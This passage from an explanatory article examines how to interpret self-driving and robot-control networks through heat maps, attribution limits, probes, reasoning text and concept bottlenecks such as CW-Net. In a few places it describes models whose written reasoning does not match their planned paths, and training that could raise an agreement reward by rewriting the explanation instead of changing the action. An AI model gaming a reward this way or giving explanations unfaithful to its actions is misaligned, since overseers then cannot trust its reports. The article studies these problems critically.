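They then tested three claims of their own by changing the state of a game instead of blurring its pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through it. The tunnel was bright on the heat map, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the brightness did not reliably move with the tunnel and depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

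In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, usually because it died early, yet the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, which few people would have suspected, much like the dashboard light in the driving example. But it did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would reduce its reward most.

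Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness on the heat map, although nearby enemies had also seemed brighter to the people watching. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it by themselves. They tested only one kind of agent on two games, so the results do not show how often maps mislead in general.

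### Limits on what attribution can guarantee

Heat maps are one form of feature attribution, which assigns each part of an input a share of the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the current output and the baseline output. It is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the network's output is a sum of the features' separate effects. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, have both properties.

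Suppose braking depends only on the brightness x of one patch, the baseline is 0 and the current value is 1. In network A, braking equals x. In network B, braking rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. The net change in braking is 1 in both networks, so any complete method gives the patch a share of 1. But if the patch becomes slightly brighter, A brakes harder and B brakes more gently.

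Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a feature can have the same attribution in two networks that behave differently near the current input. A sufficiently flexible class of networks contains such a pair for any attribution value and any two kinds of behaviour. Without further assumptions, an engineer who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than guessing whether the output depends on a feature, or in which direction. The result does not apply to plain gradients when the changes to the input are small enough, or to any of the common methods when the network is linear.

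Real training might produce better-behaved networks than the theorem allows for, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test, and plain gradients did no better on the three image data sets. However, these tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and an engineer usually wants to know about a whole object, such as a pedestrian. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, and proposes attribution to groups instead.

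Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead changing the feature and rerunning the network many times. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence on any of ten pixels more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. This method is too slow for a moving car but feasible after a crash.

### Training a network to use different parts of the image

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tried to make a driving network easier to interpret by changing how it is trained. They started from TCP, a network that drives in the CARLA simulator using one front camera, and added a diversity loss that rewards feature maps for being active in different places. The loss calculation scales each feature map so that its values add up to at most one, takes the highest value at each location across all the maps, and adds up these highest values. Training pushes this total up. If two equally strong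 maps are each active at only one location, the total is 1 when they share that location and 2 when they don't.

They compared their network, DTCP, with their own retrained copy of TCP on two sets of routes:

| Measure | TCP, LAV routes | DTCP, LAV routes | TCP, CARLA Leaderboard | DTCP, CARLA Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 53.1 | 61.9 | 58.6 | 70.7 |
| Red lights run per km | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
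| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

DTCP drove better overall, and Mirzaie and Rosenhahn argue that better interpretability goes together with fewer infractions. But a loss that spreads activity across the image could improve driving without making the reasons for any decision clearer. Infractions can also change for reasons unrelated to interpretability. The researchers attribute TCP's better stop-sign result on the LAV routes to its slower, more hesitant driving, because the simulator counts a stop whenever the car slows to 2 metres per second in the right area.

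Weakening the diversity loss also had an uneven effect on driving. From the strongest of the six settings to the weakest, the driving scores were 42.9, 55.6, 48.2, 44.0, 60.4 and 52.7. Only two settings beat TCP's 53.1, and the paper does not report how interpretable the network was at each setting.

The direct evidence for better explanations is weak. The maps were made with EigenCam, which shows the main pattern of activation in the image-processing layers without taking the steering output into account. In one simulated town, the share of labelled road users and traffic lights that the map covered rose from 9 to 30 per cent, but the share of the map that fell on them stayed at about 2 per cent, which can happen when a map just covers more of the image.

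The researchers also correlated the map's total brightness with the steering. For one of the network's two steering outputs, the correlation was −0.22 for TCP and +0.12 for DTCP. The paper presents this as a threefold gain in explained variance, but squaring the correlations gives about 4.8% for TCP and 1.4% for DTCP, which is a threefold loss. The researchers could have tested the explanations directly by hiding the highlighted regions and checking whether DTCP's plan changed more than TCP's.

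### Hiding what the map highlights

Deletion tests check whether a map highlights the parts of an image that a model relies on. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tests maps of a vision-language model by removing pixels, starting with the brightest on the map, and measuring how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. But hiding any part of an image may disturb a network, so a fall in confidence alone does not show that the map highlighted the right part.

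*Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) tests maps for policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. It measures how much less likely the chosen action becomes when the regions a map highlights are hidden, then subtracts the average effect of random masks to correct for the effect of hiding any part of the image. Suppose the probability of "turn left" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 under the map's mask and to 0.6 under random masks. On the paper's logarithmic scale, these falls are 1.39 and 0.29, so the map's score is 1.10.

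Even a corrected score covers only the next action. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, studied whether an input matters for finishing the whole task. They divided successful runs of OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks into phases. During selected phases, they replaced one or more of the inputs (the outside camera, the wrist camera, the arm's own state and the instruction) and let the robot arm continue from wherever it ended up. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to another.

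This method identified the inputs needed for success more faithfully than a comparison method based on the immediate change in action. One reason is that the arm can compensate for a missing input. Some later inputs contributed about 3.3 times as much to success when an earlier one was missing, and the arm could finish the task without returning to its original path. A gradient map also measures only the immediate response, so it may highlight something the policy does not need. But Kim and Park treated each camera as a single input, so their method does not show which object in the picture mattered.

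### Questions that a map and an intervention can settle

Suppose an end-to-end car brakes on an empty freeway, and the heat map is bright on the shadow of a bridge. Engineers can remove the shadow from the recorded images and run the network again. If the planned path no longer includes braking, and removing other areas of the same size makes no difference, then the plan depended on the shadow. A grey or blurred patch would be unfamiliar to the network, as Atrey and colleagues warn, so it is better to fill the area with ordinary road surface or rebuild the scene in a simulator without the bridge.

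Engineers could then narrow down how the network used the shadow by moving it to the next lane, making it lighter or replacing it with a patch of fresh tar. If only dark shapes across the car's own lane cause braking, they can predict when the fault will recur and collect training images accordingly. They still would not know whether the network represented the shadow as a solid obstacle or had learned to slow down at bridges.

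A car that fails to brake is harder to diagnose. If a pedestrian is dark on the map and removing her from the image leaves the planned path unchanged, the plan did not depend on her in that scene. As with the Tempe crash, this would not show whether the network had failed to detect her or had planned badly. To find out, engineers would have to examine what the network represented between the image and the path.

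## Readable side outputs: object displays and reasoning in words

Many end-to-end controllers produce readable outputs in addition to the planned path, such as boxes around pedestrians, a map of the road or a sentence about the next manoeuvre. An engineer can use these outputs to explain why a car failed to brake only if the car's action depended on them, and an output can be correct even when the action doesn't depend on it.

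### Two ways to wire a display

A network can compute a readable output z from its shared activations h, then compute the action a from z alone. An error in z then carries over into the action, and an engineer who overwrites z can change what the car does. If the network instead computes z and a in separate branches from h, overwriting z has no effect on the action.

The second wiring can produce a correct display and a bad action. Suppose again that everyone in the driving recordings crosses at painted stripes. Let p be 1 when a person is in the road and c be 1 when a person is on stripes, and let the shared activations be h = (p + c, p − c). The display branch computes half the sum of the two numbers, which is p, and the braking branch computes half their difference, which is c.

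| Scene | Activations | Pedestrian on display | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the road | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Person on stripes | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Person away from stripes | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The display can get the last scene right because engineers can train it on labelled photographs of people in any setting. The recorded drives contain only the first two scenes, in which the display and the braking always match, so an engineer watching both would reasonably conclude that the car brakes for pedestrians.

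Many real designs combine the two wirings. The planner receives both some version of the readable output and the shared activations, so it may use the readable output a lot, a little or not at all.

### Object displays in UniAD and PARA-Drive

Object displays usually come from auxiliary heads, which are extra output branches that engineers train on labels. Training minimizes the planning loss plus a weighted loss for each head, so the gradient from each head also changes the layers it shares with the planner. A head can therefore improve the driving even if the planner never receives its output.

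In UniAD, a vector that represents the car itself passes through the tracking and motion modules, where it interacts with the vectors for other road users, and then goes to the planner. The planner also reads the shared overhead grid directly, which may be why its path can stay reasonable when the tracker misses an object. When Hu and colleagues added the occupancy module to the other four, the collision rate fell from 0.72 to 0.43 per cent, while the path error barely changed. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training with the module and how much came from using its output in each plan.

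*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) removed parts of UniAD to find out which connections mattered. Under its scoring, UniAD had a collision rate of 0.40 per cent and an average path error of 0.83 metres. Without the step that pushes the path away from occupied areas, these fell to 0.16 per cent and 0.74 metres. Also cutting the connection from mapping to motion forecasting reduced them to 0.13 per cent and 0.53 metres. With the occupancy step, the action does depend on a readable output, but Weng and colleagues found that the step often produced zigzag paths near several objects. Hu and colleagues had found that the same step reduced collisions. The two teams scored collisions differently, and UniAD's original test left out collisions with pedestrians.

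They then cut the planner off from the overhead grid and gave it the output of one module at a time. For each module, they compared the readable output with the learned vectors behind it:

| Planner's input, besides the route command | Collision rate | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead grid and motion vectors | 0.13% | 0.53 m |
| Nothing else | 5.88% | 4.66 m |
| Motion module: boxes | 0.97% | 1.10 m |
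| Motion module: vectors | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Mapping module: drawn map | 1.22% | 1.59 m |
| Mapping module: vectors | 0.20% | 0.58 m |
| Occupancy module: drawn map | 1.85% | 3.26 m |
| Occupancy module: vectors | 0.38% | 0.78 m |

For every module, the planner did much better with the vectors than with the readable version, so the vectors must contain useful information that the readable version leaves out. The mapping vectors gave a collision rate of only 0.20 per cent, although a road map shows no vehicles. They may carry information about traffic, or the nuScenes test may seldom require that information; a network without cameras also scored 0.20 per cent under the same rules.

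In the final PARA-Drive design, the planner reads only the overhead grid, the route command and, optionally, the car's own motion. Mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy run in parallel and send nothing to the planner, so engineers can switch all three off while the car is driving without changing the planned path. With these modules off, PARA-Drive ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

Leaving a module out of training is different, because the shared layers then develop without it:

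| Modules used in training | Collision rate | Path error | Off the road | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| No mapping | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| No occupancy | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| No motion forecasting | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% | 4.49% |

So training the side modules helped the shared layers learn something the planner needs, but the planner doesn't use their displays when it makes a plan. The displays show information about the scene, not what the planner took from the overhead grid. Weng and colleagues' claim that the design does not compromise interpretability, because engineers can turn the displays on for safety checks or for passengers, therefore holds only for the scene information. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, make the same criticism of auxiliary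 heads in general, although their own planner has one that estimates depth.

An object display can prevent a crash even if the planner doesn't use it. If the display shows a pedestrian on the planned path, a separate check can brake the car, regardless of what the planner was responding to.

The results for parallel modules also conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, whose version with separate branches planned worse than full UniAD. The two studies used different networks and scoring, and neither tested its design in closed loop. *DriveTransformer* (2025) criticises PARA-Drive for lacking closed-loop tests, a limitation Weng and colleagues acknowledge. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) nevertheless cites PARA-Drive for the claim that engineers can remove selected modules while preserving closed-loop performance.

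### Linear probes

An auxiliary head outputs only what engineers chose before training. They can look for other information afterwards with a linear probe. They run labelled frames through the trained network, save the activations h from one layer, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to a known quantity, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian. If the probe also predicts the distance on new frames, the layer contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The network's weights stay fixed, so fitting the probe cannot add this information to the layer.

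Engineers keep the probe simple so that it does little computing of its own. A large network trained on the same activations might work out the distance from visual detail that the layer had only passed along. Even a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels exactly, including random ones, if each frame has 512 activations and there are only 400 frames. Testing the probe on new frames shows whether this has happened. Engineers can also train a second probe on a copy of the network with random weights, to see how much of the score comes from the images rather than from what the network learned.

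A probe may also measure something other than its label. Cars slow down before most red lights, so a probe for red lights may detect deceleration instead. Engineers can check this by testing the probe on frames where the car slows without a red light, such as when it approaches a queue under a green light.

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the controller may not use the information the probe finds. In the stripes example, a probe for pedestrians would learn the weights (½, ½) and be right in every scene, while the brakes use (½, −½). These directions are perpendicular, so changing the activations along the probe's direction would not affect the braking. Unused information is probably common in VLAs, because the vision-language model inside them learned to describe many things that are irrelevant to driving or moving a robot arm. Engineers have to change the activations and watch the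 action to test whether the controller uses the information, as researchers have done with robot policies.

A probe can also fail when the activations contain the answer. Suppose the answer is the product of two activations, each either +1 or −1. The next layers could compute that product, but a linear probe would do no better than guessing, because no weighted sum of the two activations can recover it.

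### How driving models learn to give reasons

VLAs can also describe their decisions in words. Wayve's first LINGO model commented on driving, and its successor, LINGO-2, produces words and driving actions. Waymo's EMMA can describe the scene and the important objects in it before it writes its path. A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. For robot arms, a method called embodied chain-of-thought trains a policy to write its plan, current subtask and the positions of objects before it moves.

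A sentence can influence the action only if the model writes it first, because a language model takes its earlier output as input at every step. Even then, the model still has the images, so it can plan from them directly and make little use of what it has written.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model that uses a sequence of camera images, the car's recent motion, reasoning in words and a path, where each part depends on everything before it. The reasoning briefly states a decision and its cause, such as slowing down for speed bumps. A component called the action expert then produces the path as 64 points covering about six seconds.

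NVIDIA trained the model in several stages, starting from a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason. It taught the model to output paths, then to imitate reasoning from a new data set built using automatic labelling and human work. Each example links evidence in the scene to a specific driving decision. According to NVIDIA, earlier data sets often gave vague advice to be cautious, or cited irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some labellers had also seen the whole clip, so their explanations referred to events that had not happened yet, which a model could only learn to guess.

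In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reasoning that another large model graded as good and for agreement between the reasoning and the path. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved reasoning quality by 45 per cent and agreement by 37 per cent. To score agreement, a program must translate the reasoning and the path into the same terms. It could, for example, extract "slow down, keep straight" from the sentence, derive a manoeuvre from the path's changes in speed and heading, and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

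Training can increase such a reward without making the path depend on the words. Suppose the sentence is "stop for the cyclist" but the path continues at full speed. Training could increase the reward by changing the path to a stop or by changing the sentence to "continue, the cyclist is clear". Even if the path changes to a stop, the network may have planned it from the car's existing deceleration and produced the sentence about the cyclist separately.

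NVIDIA argues that the reasoning should be "a functional component" of the controller, not just an aid to interpretation. It reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent better on difficult cases than a version that output only paths. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. These results suggest that reasoning improved the driving, but the improvement could have come from training, as it did with PARA-Drive's side modules. Another driving system, DiMA, learns from a language model in training and then drives without one. Guan and colleagues describe this method, called distillation, as a way to reduce the computation needed for reasoning. To find out whether a path depends on the words, researchers need to change the words without changing the trained network.

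### Editing the reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models and had each model plan again with the same images and other inputs. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, inserted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision, or negated it with a template. For example, "nudge left" around a stopped truck became "nudge right".

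A path can shift slightly whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning does not. The team therefore also paraphrased each original text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If a rewritten decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, the effect of the new meaning would be 0.6 metres. For scale, they also measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average movement in metres:

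| Model and data set | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
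| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing or meaningless text than to text with the opposite meaning. Their paths depended on having something in the reasoning slot, but only weakly on its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 barely responded to deletion but responded consistently to each change of meaning. It was the only one of the four models whose path clearly depended on the content of its reasoning.

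The effect was still small. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote Alpamayo-1.5's decisions, the end of the path moved by an average of 2.1 metres. By comparison, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 60 metres in six seconds, but if it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it stops after 20. Following a new instruction to stop would move the end of its path by 40 metres. Many of the edits involved a smaller change than a full stop, and the average may include a few scenes with large movements, but the model evidently did not follow most of the new decisions in full.

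That may be good for safety. If a pedestrian is in the road and the text has been altered to describe a clear road, a car should trust its cameras. The test shows that these models' sentences are incomplete explanations of what they do, not that the models drive badly. Blank cameras are also a severe comparison, since the models were trained to drive with images.

NVIDIA's two models share the same architecture. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 had gone through reinforcement learning, but the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not. Alpamayo-1.5's stronger response suggests that reinforcement learning can make the path depend more on the words, although one pair of models is weak evidence. The Alpamayo-R1 result does not contradict NVIDIA's claim that reinforcement learning, the final training stage, increased agreement by 37 per cent, because the tested version had not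 gone through that stage.

### Agreement without dependence

Manalu and colleagues also measured how often the reasoning and the path agreed in the unedited outputs. They selected scenes in which the reasoning described a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-R1's path did so in 59 of 121 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, about what chance would give.

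The path of the model with the best agreement thus depended little on its words, while the model that responded most to its words had poor agreement. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as part of its input, so an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left, even if neither affected the other.

The measure may partly explain the poor result for the Alpamayo models. Their sentences often describe a small nudge around an obstacle, which could be over before a six-second path ends, and on a bend the road largely determines where the path finishes. It is harder to explain one example this way, in which Alpamayo-1.5 generated a sentence giving a stopped truck as the reason to nudge right. When the researchers removed the truck from the images, the sentence changed to a nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

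That example comes from a second experiment, in which the team erased from the image the object that a model had given as its reason, then had the model write new reasoning and plan again. They did this for 104 objects with AutoVLA, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 157 with Alpamayo-1.5, and discarded images that still showed traces of the object, such as the glow of a missing car's tail lights. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present, so it did depend on the images, but the new path did not always match the new decision.

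*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* reports a less encouraging result from a related test, which masked the object that had caused an accident, an irrelevant object or part of the background, and counted how often decisions changed. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was hidden. Most of the models, including models trained to reason about what would have happened otherwise, changed theirs about equally often in all three cases. A model may stop mentioning an object once it is gone even if the decision never relied on that object.

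Good answers about a scene do not guarantee good paths either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affect the car. At a junction, for example, a green light lets the car proceed, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter only after stepping out, and a parked van may not matter at all. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. The team also asked for paths under changed conditions, such as a red light instead of a green one. Models with better answers did not tend to produce more accurate paths. Because this result compares different models, it does not show whether any single model uses its own reasoning, but it suggests that engineers cannot judge the planning from the quality of the explanations.

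### Separating the words from the images

When the team erased an object, both the images and the reasoning changed, so a new path could have resulted from either. Researchers can separate the two by mixing them. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian and its reasoning is "stop for the pedestrian". Engineers remove her from the images and save the new reasoning, "continue, the road is clear". They then run the planner on all four combinations, perhaps with these results:

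| Images | Reasoning supplied | Planned speed after three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | Stop | 0 m/s |
| Pedestrian removed | Continue | 10 m/s |
| Pedestrian present | Continue | 1 m/s |
| Pedestrian removed | Stop | 8 m/s |

Changing only the words raises the planned speed by 1 metre per second, while changing only the images raises it by 8. The car stopped mainly because of what the planner took directly from the images, even though its sentence correctly named the pedestrian. Retraining the model to write better reasoning would probably do little to improve its braking. If the two increases were swapped, most of the effect would have passed through the words, and errors in the reasoning would be the first to fix.

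## Forcing decisions through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, the network first scores a fixed list of concepts that people have named, such as "close to cyclist", and then computes its action from those scores alone. Overwriting a score can therefore change what the car does. A driving model that writes out its reasoning can still plan directly from the images, and if its planner doesn't use the written reasoning, changing that text doesn't affect the car's action.

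### Concept bottlenecks in image classifiers

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a simple way to build one. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, and add a loss that pushes each unit towards a human label. If f is the part of the network up to that layer and g is the rest, joint training minimises

L = ℓ(g(f(x)), a\*) + λ Σⱼ ℓ(fⱼ(x), cⱼ\*)

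where a\* is the correct answer, cⱼ\* is the correct label for concept j, and λ sets how much concept errors count. The second term is of the kind that an auxiliary head adds.

There are two other ways to train the network. In sequential training, f learns the concepts first and g then learns from f's scores. In independent training, g learns from the correct concept labels and receives f's scores only once the network is in use.

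Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee X-rays, with ten clinical signs as concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour:

| Training | Error in grading arthritis | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between two and seven percentage points. It also lets a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image change that score, and the network will then compute a new grade. Simulated corrections improved accuracy substantially. However, Koh and colleagues warn that these corrections may not give meaningful results if the network often gets the concepts wrong.

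### How CW-Net rebuilds the last step of a planner

Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional applied the idea to a car. They published their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in *Nature* in September 2026.

The method starts with a trained planner. Its scene encoder turns the car's surroundings into activations. Its last layer, the reward layer, assigns a reward to each path in a set of candidates, and the car follows the path with the highest reward.

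The team replaced the reward layer with two new parts. A concept classifier turns the encoder's activations into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and a new reward layer ranks the paths using only those scores. The new layer can therefore rank one path above another only if their concept scores differ.

The team froze the encoder's weights and trained the new parts to produce concept scores that matched labels and a ranking that reproduced the original planner's choices. The training set contained 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

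A simplified version with two concepts shows how an engineer could use the design. Suppose the reward is 2 × "making progress" − 5 × "approaching stopped vehicle":

| Path | Making progress | Approaching stopped vehicle | Reward | Reward with the vehicle score set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 0.9 | −2.5 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The car stops because −0.5 is the higher reward. If the vehicle score were set to zero, the car would continue, so the stop depended on that score.

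The new layers hardly affected driving performance, which differed from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1 per cent, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). Tomov works at Motional and was one of the study's two senior authors. A planner trained to copy another's choices can reach them by a different process, so CW-Net's concepts explain the rebuilt planner but not necessarily the original. They explain the car's behaviour only while the rebuilt planner is driving.

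### How often the concepts were right

In an earlier version of the study, the team reported concept accuracy of 54 per cent, precision of 23 per cent (the share of the classifier's positive answers that were correct) and recall of 77 per cent (the share of real cases it found).

Suppose a concept is present in 164 of 1,000 cases. A classifier with these figures finds 126 of them and misses 38, but it also reports the concept in 422 cases where it is absent. It is right 540 times. A program that always answered "absent" would be right 836 times but useless, so accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. A designer might also accept false alarms to miss fewer cyclists. Still, more than three in four of the classifier's positive answers would be wrong. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports classification errors in the published version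 too, citing its supplementary results.

The display can still be faithful when the classifier makes such errors. If the classifier wrongly gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a high score and the car stops because of it, the display correctly shows what the planner used. But a driver who read the score as a description of the road would be misled.

### A traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny's team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver. The planner was an earlier, experimental version with what Tomov calls "notable gaps", so it was useful for finding faults, though it is a poor guide to how Motional's current cars drive.

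In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no stopped vehicle was there. Tomov attributes this false vehicle to the planner's past training data.

Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, and the display suggested a high vehicle score as a more likely cause. The team could have tested whether the stop depended on that score by setting it to zero, as in the example above, but Tomov does not describe such a test. Neither the cone's removal nor the display showed what in the scene had raised the score. To find that out, the team would have had to change the scene further or examine the frozen encoder.

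The cyclist test is more worrying because the car seemed to behave well. It stopped each time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver believed the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the display showed only a low score for "close to cyclist", so the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency braking system had overridden it each time.

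MIT News attributes the fault to a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown reports more precisely that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not configured to take cyclists as input. The encoder therefore had no direct information about the cyclist to pass to the concept classifier.

In the cyclist test, an emergency braking system outside the bottleneck stopped the car, so the concept scores could explain the planned path but not the stop. This contradicts Tomov's further claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking.

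### What the separate perception module contributed

A low cyclist score alone does not reveal its cause. Perception may have missed the cyclist, the planner may never have received the detection, or the encoder may have represented the cyclist in a form that the concept classifier failed to recognise.

Kenny's team could tell them apart because this planner worked from a symbolic description of the road and its users, supplied by a separate perception module, rather than from raw camera images. Investigators could check whether the perception module had detected the cyclist and then whether the planner accepted that kind of object. The NTSB made the same kind of check on Uber's software after the Tempe crash. CW-Net gave the driver a reason to be suspicious, but the interface between perception and planning allowed the team to locate the fault.

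### Predicting what the car will do

The team also tested whether concept displays help people anticipate a car's behaviour. One online study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, according to The Rundown. Another, on situational awareness, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed responses from 99 people who passed attention checks. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events in the second study.

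The larger study used recordings from public roads, where a person was driving the car, so CW-Net's concepts could not have caused the car's movements. The concepts may have helped simply by drawing attention to a stopped vehicle or a cyclist, which an ordinary object display might also do. The improvement is evidence that such labels are useful to people, but only weak evidence that they helped because of their causal role in the planner.

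The Rundown reports that CW-Net's project page describes the system as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. Nobody has yet established whether the system reduces crashes.

### Scores that carry more than their names

It is odd that driving barely changed when concept errors were frequent. Most of the benchmark may have been easy, or the scores may have been good enough to rank paths even when they were on the wrong side of a yes-or-no threshold. A concept score can also contain information unrelated to its name, which researchers call concept leakage.

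Suppose the score for "close to cyclist" is 0.10 beside an empty kerb and 0.12 beside a parked van. Both would look like "no cyclist" on a display, but a reward layer could learn to favour slower paths whenever the score exceeds 0.11. The car would then slow for parked vans, even though its decision depended entirely on a named concept. An engineer who set the score to zero would find that the car no longer slowed, and might wrongly conclude that it had been responding to a cyclist.

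In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) report an example of this with handwritten digits. They trained one network to score two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on images that included no fours or fives, so the correct label for both was always "no". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It should have done no better than guessing, at 50 per cent, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

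The scores were informative because they varied continuously. A score depends on how far an image lies from the classifier's boundary between "yes" and "no", and that distance carries information about the image's shape. The first network was never trained on odd and even digits, so training the concepts separately does not prevent leakage.

Joint training can make the problem worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent quantities, and the task was to decide whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had units for only the first two. When those two have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third. A network given the correct labels for the first two had an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two scores contained enough information about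 the third quantity to predict it with an AUC of about 0.75.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true concept label, Ĉ the network's representation of it and Y the correct answer. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the representation contains more information about the answer than the true label does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the same inequality holds with another concept in place of Y.

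CW-Net has the conditions for both. Its frozen encoder was trained to choose paths, not to name concepts, so its activations contain many details that could help the new layers copy the original planner. In MIT News, Kenny calls CW-Net "causally faithful", which is right in the sense that the chosen path depends on the concept scores. But each score may also depend on things its name doesn't describe.

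### Measuring and limiting leakage

To test for leakage, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the network's concept scores. If the second does better, the scores contain information about the answer that the true labels don't. For CW-Net, the answer would be the path the planner chose.

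*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input affect a concept score and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This result is less secure than the digit experiment's because it relies on after-the-fact attribution, which can mislead.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.10 and 0.12 and give many similar paths identical rewards, so the planner could not rank them. Rounding also wouldn't guarantee that the scores carry only information about their named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a good deal about an image.

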